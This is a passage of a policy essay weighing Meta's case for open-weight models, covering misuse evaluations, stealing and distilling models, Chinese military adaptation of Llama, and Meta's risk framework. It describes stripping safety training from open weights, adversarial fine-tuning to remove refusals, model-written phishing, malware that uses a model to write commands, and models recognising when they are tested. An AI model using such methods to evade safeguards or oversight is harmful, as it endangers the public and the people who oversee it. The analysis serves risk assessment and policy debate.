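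The phishing test was less reassuring. One model, playing the attacker, tried to persuade another, playing the target, to install malware or reveal company secrets. Each attacker had 250 invented targets, with details such as their jobs and interests. Four people also rated a small sample of the conversations from one (very poor) to five (excellent), giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 405B 2.62 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that criminals might use Llama for moderately convincing large-scale phishing, but no more effectively than other models they could already get.

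Simulated victims may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a version of the test in which the 70B model was both victim and judge. It scored 24% of the 70B attacker's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the larger 405B's. Mowshowitz wondered whether the 70B model did better because it was also the judge.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

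Mowshowitz was more than 99% confident that Llama 3.1 was safe enough to release, but he didn't think Meta's tests had shown it. His confidence came from experience with other models about as capable as GPT-4. Since users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open weights, he gave little weight to tests of a model that still had them. If such a model refuses a volunteer's question about a toxin, the test doesn't show whether it could have answered. He would give only partial weight even to tests of a version without safeguards, because an attacker could also fine-tune the model and connect it to other software.

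Joshua Saxe, a Meta security researcher, replied to Ladish by pointing to Meta's published security tests and paper. This is a fair answer to anyone who suspects Meta of hiding its tests, but it doesn't settle whether Meta tested the right version.

The paper Saxe pointed to partly answers Mowshowitz's objection. In the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama, which are not trained to refuse, so the objection has little force against that result. It is harder to dismiss for the studies with volunteers, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify whether they had such a version. Some of Meta's suggested remedies have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues recommend that companies hosting Llama monitor its use and run Meta's filters, but a criminal running a private copy will do neither.

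A year later, OpenAI designed tests around the same objection before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier open releases, citing Llama 3's paper among others, for measuring how often the published version refused unsafe requests. This is a little unfair to Meta, given the phishing test, but it identifies the general problem. The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. Playing that attacker themselves, they produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused, and trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

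In biology, the extra training made the model very good at answering written questions, including questions about the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one measure and lower on the rest. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

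The extra training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3, and in simulated company networks every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, so hacking training didn't help much. An attacker could let the model try the same problem many times, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts to bring the average success rate on professional-level puzzles to 75%. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws at home, but probably not to someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

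Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added only a small marginal risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated the advance gpt-oss made, which strengthens their conclusion. But most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results had wide margins of error.

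Their conclusion also depended on when they reached it. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. But in July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, it began treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The finding that every model fell well short of High in hacking was also soon out of date. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to that model's system card, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", a more serious level. An open model that matches these would need a new assessment.

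Wallace and colleagues warned that assessing marginal risk alone could miss a gradual rise in danger. If each new open model were 10% more dangerous than the one before, the danger would more than double after eight releases, even though each developer could honestly report a small marginal risk. The researchers therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk too.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It also warns that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes reassuring pre-release results harder to trust. It proposes matching the level of scrutiny to the danger, with the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for any open model that overtakes the best closed ones.

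### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If users can remove refusals, developers can instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. Zuckerberg had mentioned this possibility to Dwarkesh Patel. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI. They removed documents about biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of such material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by other methods, and did as well as ordinary models on unrelated subjects.

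An important weakness of filtering was that the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering is therefore least effective against the person in Zuckerberg's test, who has a search engine and wants to know what a model adds. That person could find a procedure by searching and use the model to explain it.

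OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. The company had removed some hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and cut the amount of text in several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to be worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, but gpt-oss did just as well. They saw one possible advantage in this, because an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

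The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a body of knowledge, whereas OpenAI mostly reduced how often its model was trained on biology, and a model with less exposure may still learn most of the subject. The OpenAI tests also included finding errors in experiments, which depends on general reasoning as well as memory. Filtering looks promising for keeping specific dangerous knowledge out of a small model, but it is less certain to protect a frontier model that can work out information missing from its training data.

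### Novices in a real laboratory

Unlike the studies above, a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) put participants in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices carried out harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This would surprise anyone who had seen only how well the models answered written questions about biology. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in doing the work, and reading a good explanation doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to do it.

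However, so few people succeeded that the main result is a weak test. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The five separate tasks are more informative. People with language models did somewhat better on four of them, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

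Zuckerberg could reasonably cite this trial. Llama 3.1 was nearly a year old when the trial began, and if stronger models gave beginners at most modest help, Llama 3.1 would probably have given them little. But the result applies only to mid-2025 models and to novices with a few weeks to work, so it cannot show how much a newer model would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial suggests that, for the models of that time, such help was mostly hypothetical.

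### What people have actually done with open models

According to Mowshowitz, Ladish wrote in July 2024 that most of the attacks he had seen used GPT-4. Ladish explained that attackers almost always want the best model but might settle for a slightly weaker one if the best one refuses too often. He thought Llama 405B might be the first open model they would choose instead.

In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported on CopyCop, a Russian influence network that fills imitation news sites with machine-written articles. The company judged that CopyCop was very likely running its own uncensored models based on Llama 3 instead of relying on Western companies' services.

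In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, emailed to officials, that used an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write the commands it would run on a victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which left a trail that running a private copy would not have.

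Some reported cases are weaker evidence of misuse than they first appear. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware using the smaller gpt-oss model, within weeks of that model's release. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. NTIA mentions an earlier case, but says only that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download people's login details.

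The record of misuse is longer and more detailed for closed models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Closed models might therefore seem more dangerous to someone who only counted the reported cases.

### Why the counts mislead

Anthropic could describe that campaign because the attackers sent their requests to its computers. Kapoor and colleagues explain that Meta normally can't see how Llama is used, because people may run it on their own machines, on rented computers, or through a company that hosts models, and the developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of these cases. A hosting company at least knows which model it is running and could work with the developer to watch for misuse, but no such company is involved when people run a copy on their own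 machines.

Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times in a month and open models 200 times. If the closed companies detect half of their cases and investigators trace only 2% of the open-model cases, the public record will show 50 cases for closed models and four for open ones. These numbers are invented, and closed models may well attract more misuse, because they have far more capable versions and enormous numbers of users. We can't tell from the public record which kind is misused more, because nobody knows what share of cases investigators miss.

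In early 2025, OpenAI found accounts, apparently run from China, that were using ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama. OpenAI learned about this use of Llama only because the operators had also used ChatGPT.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running open models and that anyone could reach over the internet. The researchers could read the standing instructions that some owners had given their models, and judged that roughly 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. The sample leaves out careful criminals, who would not leave their machines exposed, and instructions that could enable harm don't prove that any occurred.

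Reports from closed developers have their own distortions. They include attempts that the company stopped, and each company decides which cases to publish. A company that sells a closed model also has some interest in showing that it watches its customers closely. Meta could not publish an equally thorough report on Llama even if it wanted to, because it would not have the information.

Sexual images made without consent are easier to track than harmful text, because the harm lies in the picture itself, which victims and journalists can find. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore point to real incidents involving open image models. A phishing email or propaganda article doesn't show where it came from, so the record of misuse is more reliable for images than for text.

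### Where the evidence points the same way

For ordinary deception, the experimental results are consistent with the recorded misuse. In Meta's test, Llama could produce moderately convincing phishing, and NTIA expected open weights to help attackers most with social engineering and phishing in the near term. CopyCop's articles are a related use. None of this shows that open weights have greatly increased the total amount of fraud or propaganda, which people were already producing with closed models and by hand.

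The experiments found that models up to mid-2025 gave little help with causing catastrophic harm, and no publicly known mass-casualty biological attack has involved a language model. But such attacks were extremely rare before language models existed, so their absence is weaker evidence than it might seem. A little over two years without an attack since Llama 3.1's release is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate of more than one a year. Few people believe the rate is that high, but they rely on other evidence, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

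Zuckerberg's comparison with Google holds up reasonably well for Llama 3.1 and the most dangerous weapons, but it would have to be repeated before it could justify releasing a much stronger model. NTIA noted in 2024 that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for keeping a model's weights private might arrive only after someone had published them.

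## The claim that closing models would not stop China

A fraudster uses whatever model he can rent or download. A government with a large intelligence service can also try to steal one, and Zuckerberg expects China to do so if American companies keep their models closed. His short passage on China makes several claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. Closed weights would be easy to steal, and most companies could not prevent it.
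2. If every American model were closed, the best ones would belong to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries". Start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.
3. Open development keeps the United States ahead. Zuckerberg wants the leading companies to work closely with the US government and its allies so that they are the first to use each advance.

The claim about American leadership could be true even if companies guarded their weights perfectly. Siegler noticed that the passage was blunt, when Zuckerberg could have written vaguely about "state actors".

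In his Stratechery endorsement, Ben Thompson went further than the letter. He thought China almost certainly had the best American technology already. In the passage McKay quotes, he wrote that "the U.S. will never out-China China" and that America's advantage was a pace of innovation that a state-centred system could not match.

### What fits on a thumb drive

Zuckerberg wrote that models "fit on a thumb drive". Meta published the 405-billion-parameter model with each weight stored in two bytes, so its size is

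405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes.

Shops already sold one-terabyte memory sticks in 2024, so Zuckerberg was literally right that the model would fit on one. An intruder could also send the 810-gigabyte file out over a network. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, this would take about 1.8 hours. The version that Meta compressed to one byte per weight would take half as long.

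Heim, the RAND researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the file's size. In his reply, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, he argued that companies can more easily prevent or notice a theft of hundreds of gigabytes than a theft of code or ideas. If a company limited the computers that hold its weights to sending out 10 megabits per second in total, the 810 gigabytes would take seven and a half days to leave. Someone might notice a week of steady traffic from machines that normally send out short pieces of text. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte would still need almost two days. Copying the weights to a thumb drive would avoid the network, so the company must also control who can get near the machines.

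Techniques are much harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies could protect the techniques behind their models. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

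This supports Heim's comparison, but it also supports Zuckerberg's argument. If Chinese laboratories can pick up the methods, they can train strong models without American weights. That doesn't mean Meta should publish the weights too. Mowshowitz pointed out that Meta keeps many internal details private and tries to protect them.

### How well companies could guard their weights

Shortly before the letter appeared, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how weights could be stolen, for which it interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and staging an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. One USB cable, sold for $180, can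 give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

RAND then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Controls on who can open sensitive files, fairly regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for staff |
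| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, eight independent layers |

RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A company would probably need help from national security agencies, and some of the work would take years. A model that paying customers use over the internet is especially difficult to protect because the company cannot keep it offline.

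RAND's specialists disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave. Some considered such limits extremely useful, but others thought they would get in the way of legitimate work without stopping thieves.

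Companies were well short of level 5. The speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few were starting on parts of level 4. Companies don't publish their security levels, so this is one person's estimate.

Zuckerberg was probably right that China could have stolen a leading model in 2024 if it had tried hard enough. He was less convincing in treating this vulnerability as permanent. McKay objected that the security of "most tech companies" hardly matters, since only a handful can build frontier models, and those few could afford to protect them. Miotti complained to Time that Zuckerberg admits the models are easy to steal and then gives them away, which is a fair criticism for the same reason.

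Mowshowitz agreed that security at the laboratories was "woefully inadequate" and wanted companies to fix it. He quoted Arthur Breitman, who pointed out that China had failed to steal or copy several important military technologies, such as nuclear submarine propellers. But Breitman had no doubt that China could build a model like Llama 3.1, because little about the model was secret or complicated.

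Mowshowitz also argued that Zuckerberg's pessimism is a reason to want a way to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, a conclusion Zuckerberg does not draw. If companies can't keep any model secret, every dangerous model they build will eventually reach America's enemies, so acting after training would be too late.

### Stealing a model and publishing it

Heim thought that publishing a model would be very different from having it stolen, even if China were certain to steal it. A thief keeps a stolen model secret so that he can exploit it unnoticed and keep his access to the developer's systems. Publishing the model gives it to everyone, including the "threat actors other than states" that Heim asked about.

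A little algebra shows how much of Zuckerberg's argument survives this objection. Let *p* be the chance that China steals the model if the developer keeps it closed, and *H* the harm China could do with it. Let *O* be the expected harm from everyone else who would misuse a published copy but could not have stolen one, and *B* the benefit to honest users. Leaving aside anything else the release might change, publishing does more good than harm if

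*B* > (1 − *p*) × *H* + *O*

Zuckerberg thinks *p* is close to one, which makes the first term on the right very small, but *O* does not depend on how good China's spies are. For Llama 3.1, Heim and Mowshowitz both thought the benefits were large enough to justify releasing it, although Mowshowitz made an exception for anyone who puts great weight on America's lead. Their disagreement with Zuckerberg matters more for a future model that a terrorist group could use but could not steal.

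The formula favors Zuckerberg's argument in one respect, because it assumes that China could do as much harm with a stolen model as with a published one. China couldn't openly give a stolen model to thousands of Chinese companies without revealing the theft, but all of them can download a published one. However, a spy who stays inside a developer's network might also take the next model, perhaps before the developer's customers get it.

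Mowshowitz found it curious that Zuckerberg expects China to steal the models and then keep them from everyone, including America's allies. But Zuckerberg fears that closing the models would have this effect, with start-ups and universities losing access while China keeps it. Whether these groups would lose out depends on what the closed companies sell. A university without the weights could still pay to use GPT-4o, though it could not examine or rebuild the model as it can with Llama.

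### What thieves are known to have taken

RAND knew of one leading model, Meta's first Llama, that had clearly leaked beyond recall. It also knew of a more doubtful case involving a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, and there was no sign that Chinese spies were involved in either case.

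By October 2026, nobody had publicly documented a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known breaches involved other secrets. In July 2024, less than three weeks before the letter, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of how its technology worked. According to the report, the hacker did not reach the systems where the company kept its models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while pursuing business plans in China. Both cases fit Heim's view that weights are easier to guard than knowledge.

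The lack of a known theft is still weak evidence that none occurred. Specialists told RAND that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND reported that most such intruders go undetected for years.

McKay asked why, if stealing models were as easy as Zuckerberg suggested, China hadn't stolen them from Google and Anthropic. China's AI had not leapt ahead over the previous year, and he thought its progress came mainly from open models such as Llama. This is a reasonable argument against Thompson's belief that China already had everything, but a stolen model would not necessarily produce a visible leap, since an intelligence agency might use it only to translate intercepted messages.

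### Llama and China's military researchers

Use of open models in China is easier to document. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) describes a model called ChatBIT. Some of its creators worked under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's military. The creators fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped later versions would help with planning and command decisions.

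Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes how ChatBIT's creators compared it with Vicuna, another model based on Llama. ChatBIT did better on scores designed for judging translations and summaries. It also correctly answered a question about the United States Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. A widely repeated figure of 90% of GPT-4's ability comes from a claim about Vicuna's general performance, so it is weak evidence of what ChatBIT can do. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities or whether anyone had put it into service.

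Researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC also used Llama 2 in simulated air combat to help decide how to jam enemy radar. Llama chose the general settings, a second program adjusted them from moment to moment, and the combined system scored roughly 25–31% higher on the measure of success used in its training. Researchers at the arms company NORINCO studied whether models such as Llama 2 could control the simulated soldiers in training exercises. Another group proposed Llama-based systems for police work.

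Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its use policy. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* reports that Meta also argued the role of an "outdated" Llama was minor next to China's own investment in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved.

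Pineau's doubts about the result may be justified, but her comparison is misleading. Fine-tuning needs little data because the model has already learned most of what it needs in its original training, which is why a hospital can adapt Llama with a few thousand summaries. The researchers needed only 100,000 records because Meta had already paid to train the model on far more data.

Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. Jamestown Foundation links ChatBIT to both versions, while RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) names Llama 2. If the researchers used the first Llama, they probably started from the leaked weights, and ChatBIT would then be evidence that Meta's early restrictions had worked poorly.

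The case shows that Llama's licence does not keep the model from China's armed forces. We cannot tell from it how much they gained, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Meta had kept Llama private. The researchers would have had other choices, since by the autumn of 2023 Tsinghua University, Baichuan and Alibaba had all released Chinese models of similar size or smaller. However, Baichuan had copied Llama's basic design, so without Llama, Chinese models might also have been weaker or come later.

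William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that America could keep China "out of the cookie jar", citing how much the two countries' best AI scientists collaborate. This supports Zuckerberg's view that closing models would not be enough, though Zuckerberg's argument was about the theft of model weights.

### American soldiers get permission

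Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to its usual ban on military use. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) describes some early uses. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

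Until then, the ban had probably restrained the United States more than China. American defence contractors have lawyers and don't want to lose contracts over a broken licence, but Meta has no practical way to enforce its terms against a Chinese military laboratory. The exception lifted the restriction for American agencies and brought Meta closer to the letter's proposal that leading companies help their own government use each advance. But it gave the government no head start, because researchers in China could download the same Llama models on the same day.

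Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a broader argument than the letter's. He expected one open standard for AI to spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not". It would become part of factories, banking and online trade, so he argued that America should want the standard to be American. On this view, it doesn't matter much that China can download Llama, because the contest is over whose model everyone else builds on.

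### DeepSeek's success in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it under a licence with almost none of Llama's conditions. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many of its chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $5.6 million, but this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

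DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch rather than building on Llama's weights. So a Chinese company came close to the frontier while the leading American models were closed, which is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that closing them would not stop China. It does little to support his argument that China would steal the models, since nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole any weights.

Meta contributed somewhat to DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek's first general language model largely followed Llama's design, and two of the six smaller models it released alongside R1 were versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. Without Meta's models and papers, DeepSeek might have progressed more slowly, or it might have learned the same things from other published research.

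DeepSeek used Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export rules, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. The restrictions therefore seem to have hindered DeepSeek without stopping it. McKay had already found it odd that Washington restricted chip sales to China but said nothing about the release of open models. Even someone who already has a model's weights needs a great many chips to serve it to millions of people, but a small military unit needs far fewer. RAND estimated that running a stolen GPT-4 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

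R1 also complicates the argument that openness favours America. Because the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods, American companies could study them and use whatever they found helpful.

### Who led after Llama

By September 2026, Chinese companies dominated open-weight models. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines results from several tests, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The next two open models in the comparison it cited, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 44, were also Chinese. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led the whole index with 58.

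In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. By August 2026 his emphasis had changed. In an essay that month, according to Nolan, he worried that China's own open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, were getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier. He did not think restricting access to foreign open models would work, and asked Washington to remove the obstacles holding back American ones. Thompson held a similar view. According to a summary of his recent articles in Stratechery's *the copium wars*, he thinks the frontier laboratories "will be fine" but that America needs open alternatives to Chinese models.

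These figures make Clegg's forecast look stronger. Developers kept building on open models after Llama fell behind, and those who wanted the strongest one increasingly had to choose a Chinese model. If Meta had kept Llama closed from the beginning, this might have happened sooner.

The same figures count against the letter's claim that openness keeps the United States ahead. America still had the strongest models, but the companies that built them kept them closed. Mowshowitz had found this part of the letter the hardest to understand, because he couldn't see how a country keeps its lead over an adversary by continually giving away what it has. He noted that nobody maintains Linux to keep America ahead in operating systems. McKay cited Apple and Nvidia as companies that had innovated for years while keeping their main technologies private. He also argued that Google's decision to open Android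 had helped its rivals, including the Chinese company Huawei.

McKay's examples show that innovation can happen without openness, but they don't show that openness slows it down. An open American standard could benefit both countries but America more, because American companies would know the technology best and other countries would depend on their updates. Zuckerberg would need evidence that this advantage outweighs whatever China gains. The leading closed laboratories also train their people in a field full of published research and use open tools such as Meta's PyTorch, so their success doesn't show what would happen if everyone became secretive.

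Mowshowitz feared that Llama 3.1's largest effect would be to help America's rivals, though he did not expect that effect to be large yet. By 2026, Chinese companies had better models than Llama 3.1, so keeping a model of that strength closed would have denied China almost nothing. The argument for closing models now applies to models that are still ahead of China's, and open models have lagged the best closed ones by only a few months on average.

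### Copying a closed model through its answers

Ordinary use also reveals some of a closed model's secrets. A laboratory can open accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic and distil their models, as the letter encouraged developers to do with Llama. Zuckerberg did not discuss how distillation affected his argument about China, although RAND had included it in its list of 38 ways to steal a model.

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges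 to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accusations came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in protecting what they sell, and Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check the account records. Even if the figures are right, it is hard to say how much the Chinese laboratories gained. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That could help a great deal in teaching a finished model to write code or use tools, but it could not replace the original training. DeepSeek's share seems too small to explain much of its success.

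If the accusations are true, they support Zuckerberg's prediction that closing models would not stop China from getting their abilities. Zuckerberg defended distillation in 2026. But keeping Claude closed made it harder to copy. The laboratories had to disguise their accounts, pay for the answers and train their own models, and they never obtained Claude's weights. Anthropic could detect the copying, close the accounts and make the next attempt more expensive. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to distil Llama 3.1 could download the weights without a false account, and Meta's licence allowed it to train other models on the answers.

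## What Meta said about future models, and what it then released

Chinese laboratories could copy Llama 3.1 freely because Meta had chosen to publish it. In April 2024, Zuckerberg set two conditions for publishing Meta's later and stronger models, but he left both out of the letter he published three months later. Meta's releases since then have been closer to what he said in April than to the letter.

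### The conditions of April 2024

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said he was strongly inclined to publish Meta's models but had not committed to releasing all of them. He said Meta would withhold a model if it showed a "qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta thought publishing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He said every product has some bad effects, and the ones that matter are those Meta could not mitigate once they appeared.

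Patel suggested that Meta say publicly which concrete findings would lead it not to publish a model, or perhaps not to use it at all. Zuckerberg did not name any thresholds in his reply.

Zuckerberg's other condition was commercial. When Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to build, Zuckerberg said it would if this helped the company, which would have to judge when the time came. Meta publishes its server designs and programming tools, but it has never published Instagram's code, because Instagram is the product. Zuckerberg said the decision would be trickier if the model itself became the product, since releasing it would make Meta's own product cheap.

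Under the safety condition, Meta would keep a dangerous model private even if the model earned nothing, and under the commercial condition it would keep a harmless one private if customers would pay for it.

The July letter has neither condition. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta tests its models to reduce risks before release, but he did not say what Meta would do if it found a risk it could not reduce. He acknowledged that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, but argued that defenders with more computing power would keep them in check.

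Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg now sounded like "a True Believer on a mission". He suspected that years of arguing for open models, inside Meta and online, had made the cause part of Zuckerberg's identity. He expected Meta to "keep releasing until stopped from doing so".

Mowshowitz's other explanation, which he hoped was the right one, was that Zuckerberg was only promoting the launch. A chief executive who has just released a model has little reason to mention future models he might withhold, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence of what he will do. Mowshowitz compared Zuckerberg's statements with his past commitments to the metaverse.

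Mowshowitz contrasted Zuckerberg with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had been looking forward to Llama 3.1 and praised its release. Critch values openness highly, but he warned that the day was approaching when publishing a frontier model this way would be irresponsible and dangerous. Zuckerberg had said much the same to Patel in April.

### Meta's written thresholds

When Zuckerberg published the letter, Meta had already accepted a version of the safety condition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies voluntarily promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

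Meta published its thresholds in February 2025 in the Frontier AI Framework, which it described as a first version that it expected to update. The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. One such outcome is an AI breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. For each outcome, Meta works out the steps an attacker would have to take (a "threat scenario") and judges how much its model would contribute.

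| Risk level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Makes possible a threat scenario that people could not carry out without it, and Meta cannot mitigate this | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |
| High | Helps significantly with a threat scenario, but not enough to carry it out | Does not release the model, and works to bring the risk down to moderate |
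| Moderate | Gives no significant help | May release the model with suitable safeguards |

Meta set no test score that separates one level from the next, because it thinks the science of evaluation is too immature for firm numbers. Its senior managers decide the level after hearing from researchers inside and outside the company. Patel got his public framework, but an outsider could not use it to predict which model Meta would withhold.

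On a strict reading, the framework would let Meta sell access to some models that it may not publish. If Meta runs a High model on its own computers, filters and monitoring might bring the risk down to moderate. They can't do this for a model that anyone can download, and refusal training does little better. Ladish reported in July 2024 that his group had removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes, for $0.50.

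In April 2026 Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a stricter version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version adds a third area of catastrophic outcomes, loss of control, to the dangers Meta must manage before deploying a model. Less than two years earlier, Zuckerberg had called loss of control science fiction in his letter and relied on openness to guard against it.

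### Llama 4 and the turn to closed models

Meta held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, reportedly because of its quality rather than safety concerns. In April 2025 Meta published two smaller Llama 4 models and announced Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta had already used it as a teacher for the smaller models. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never published the weights.

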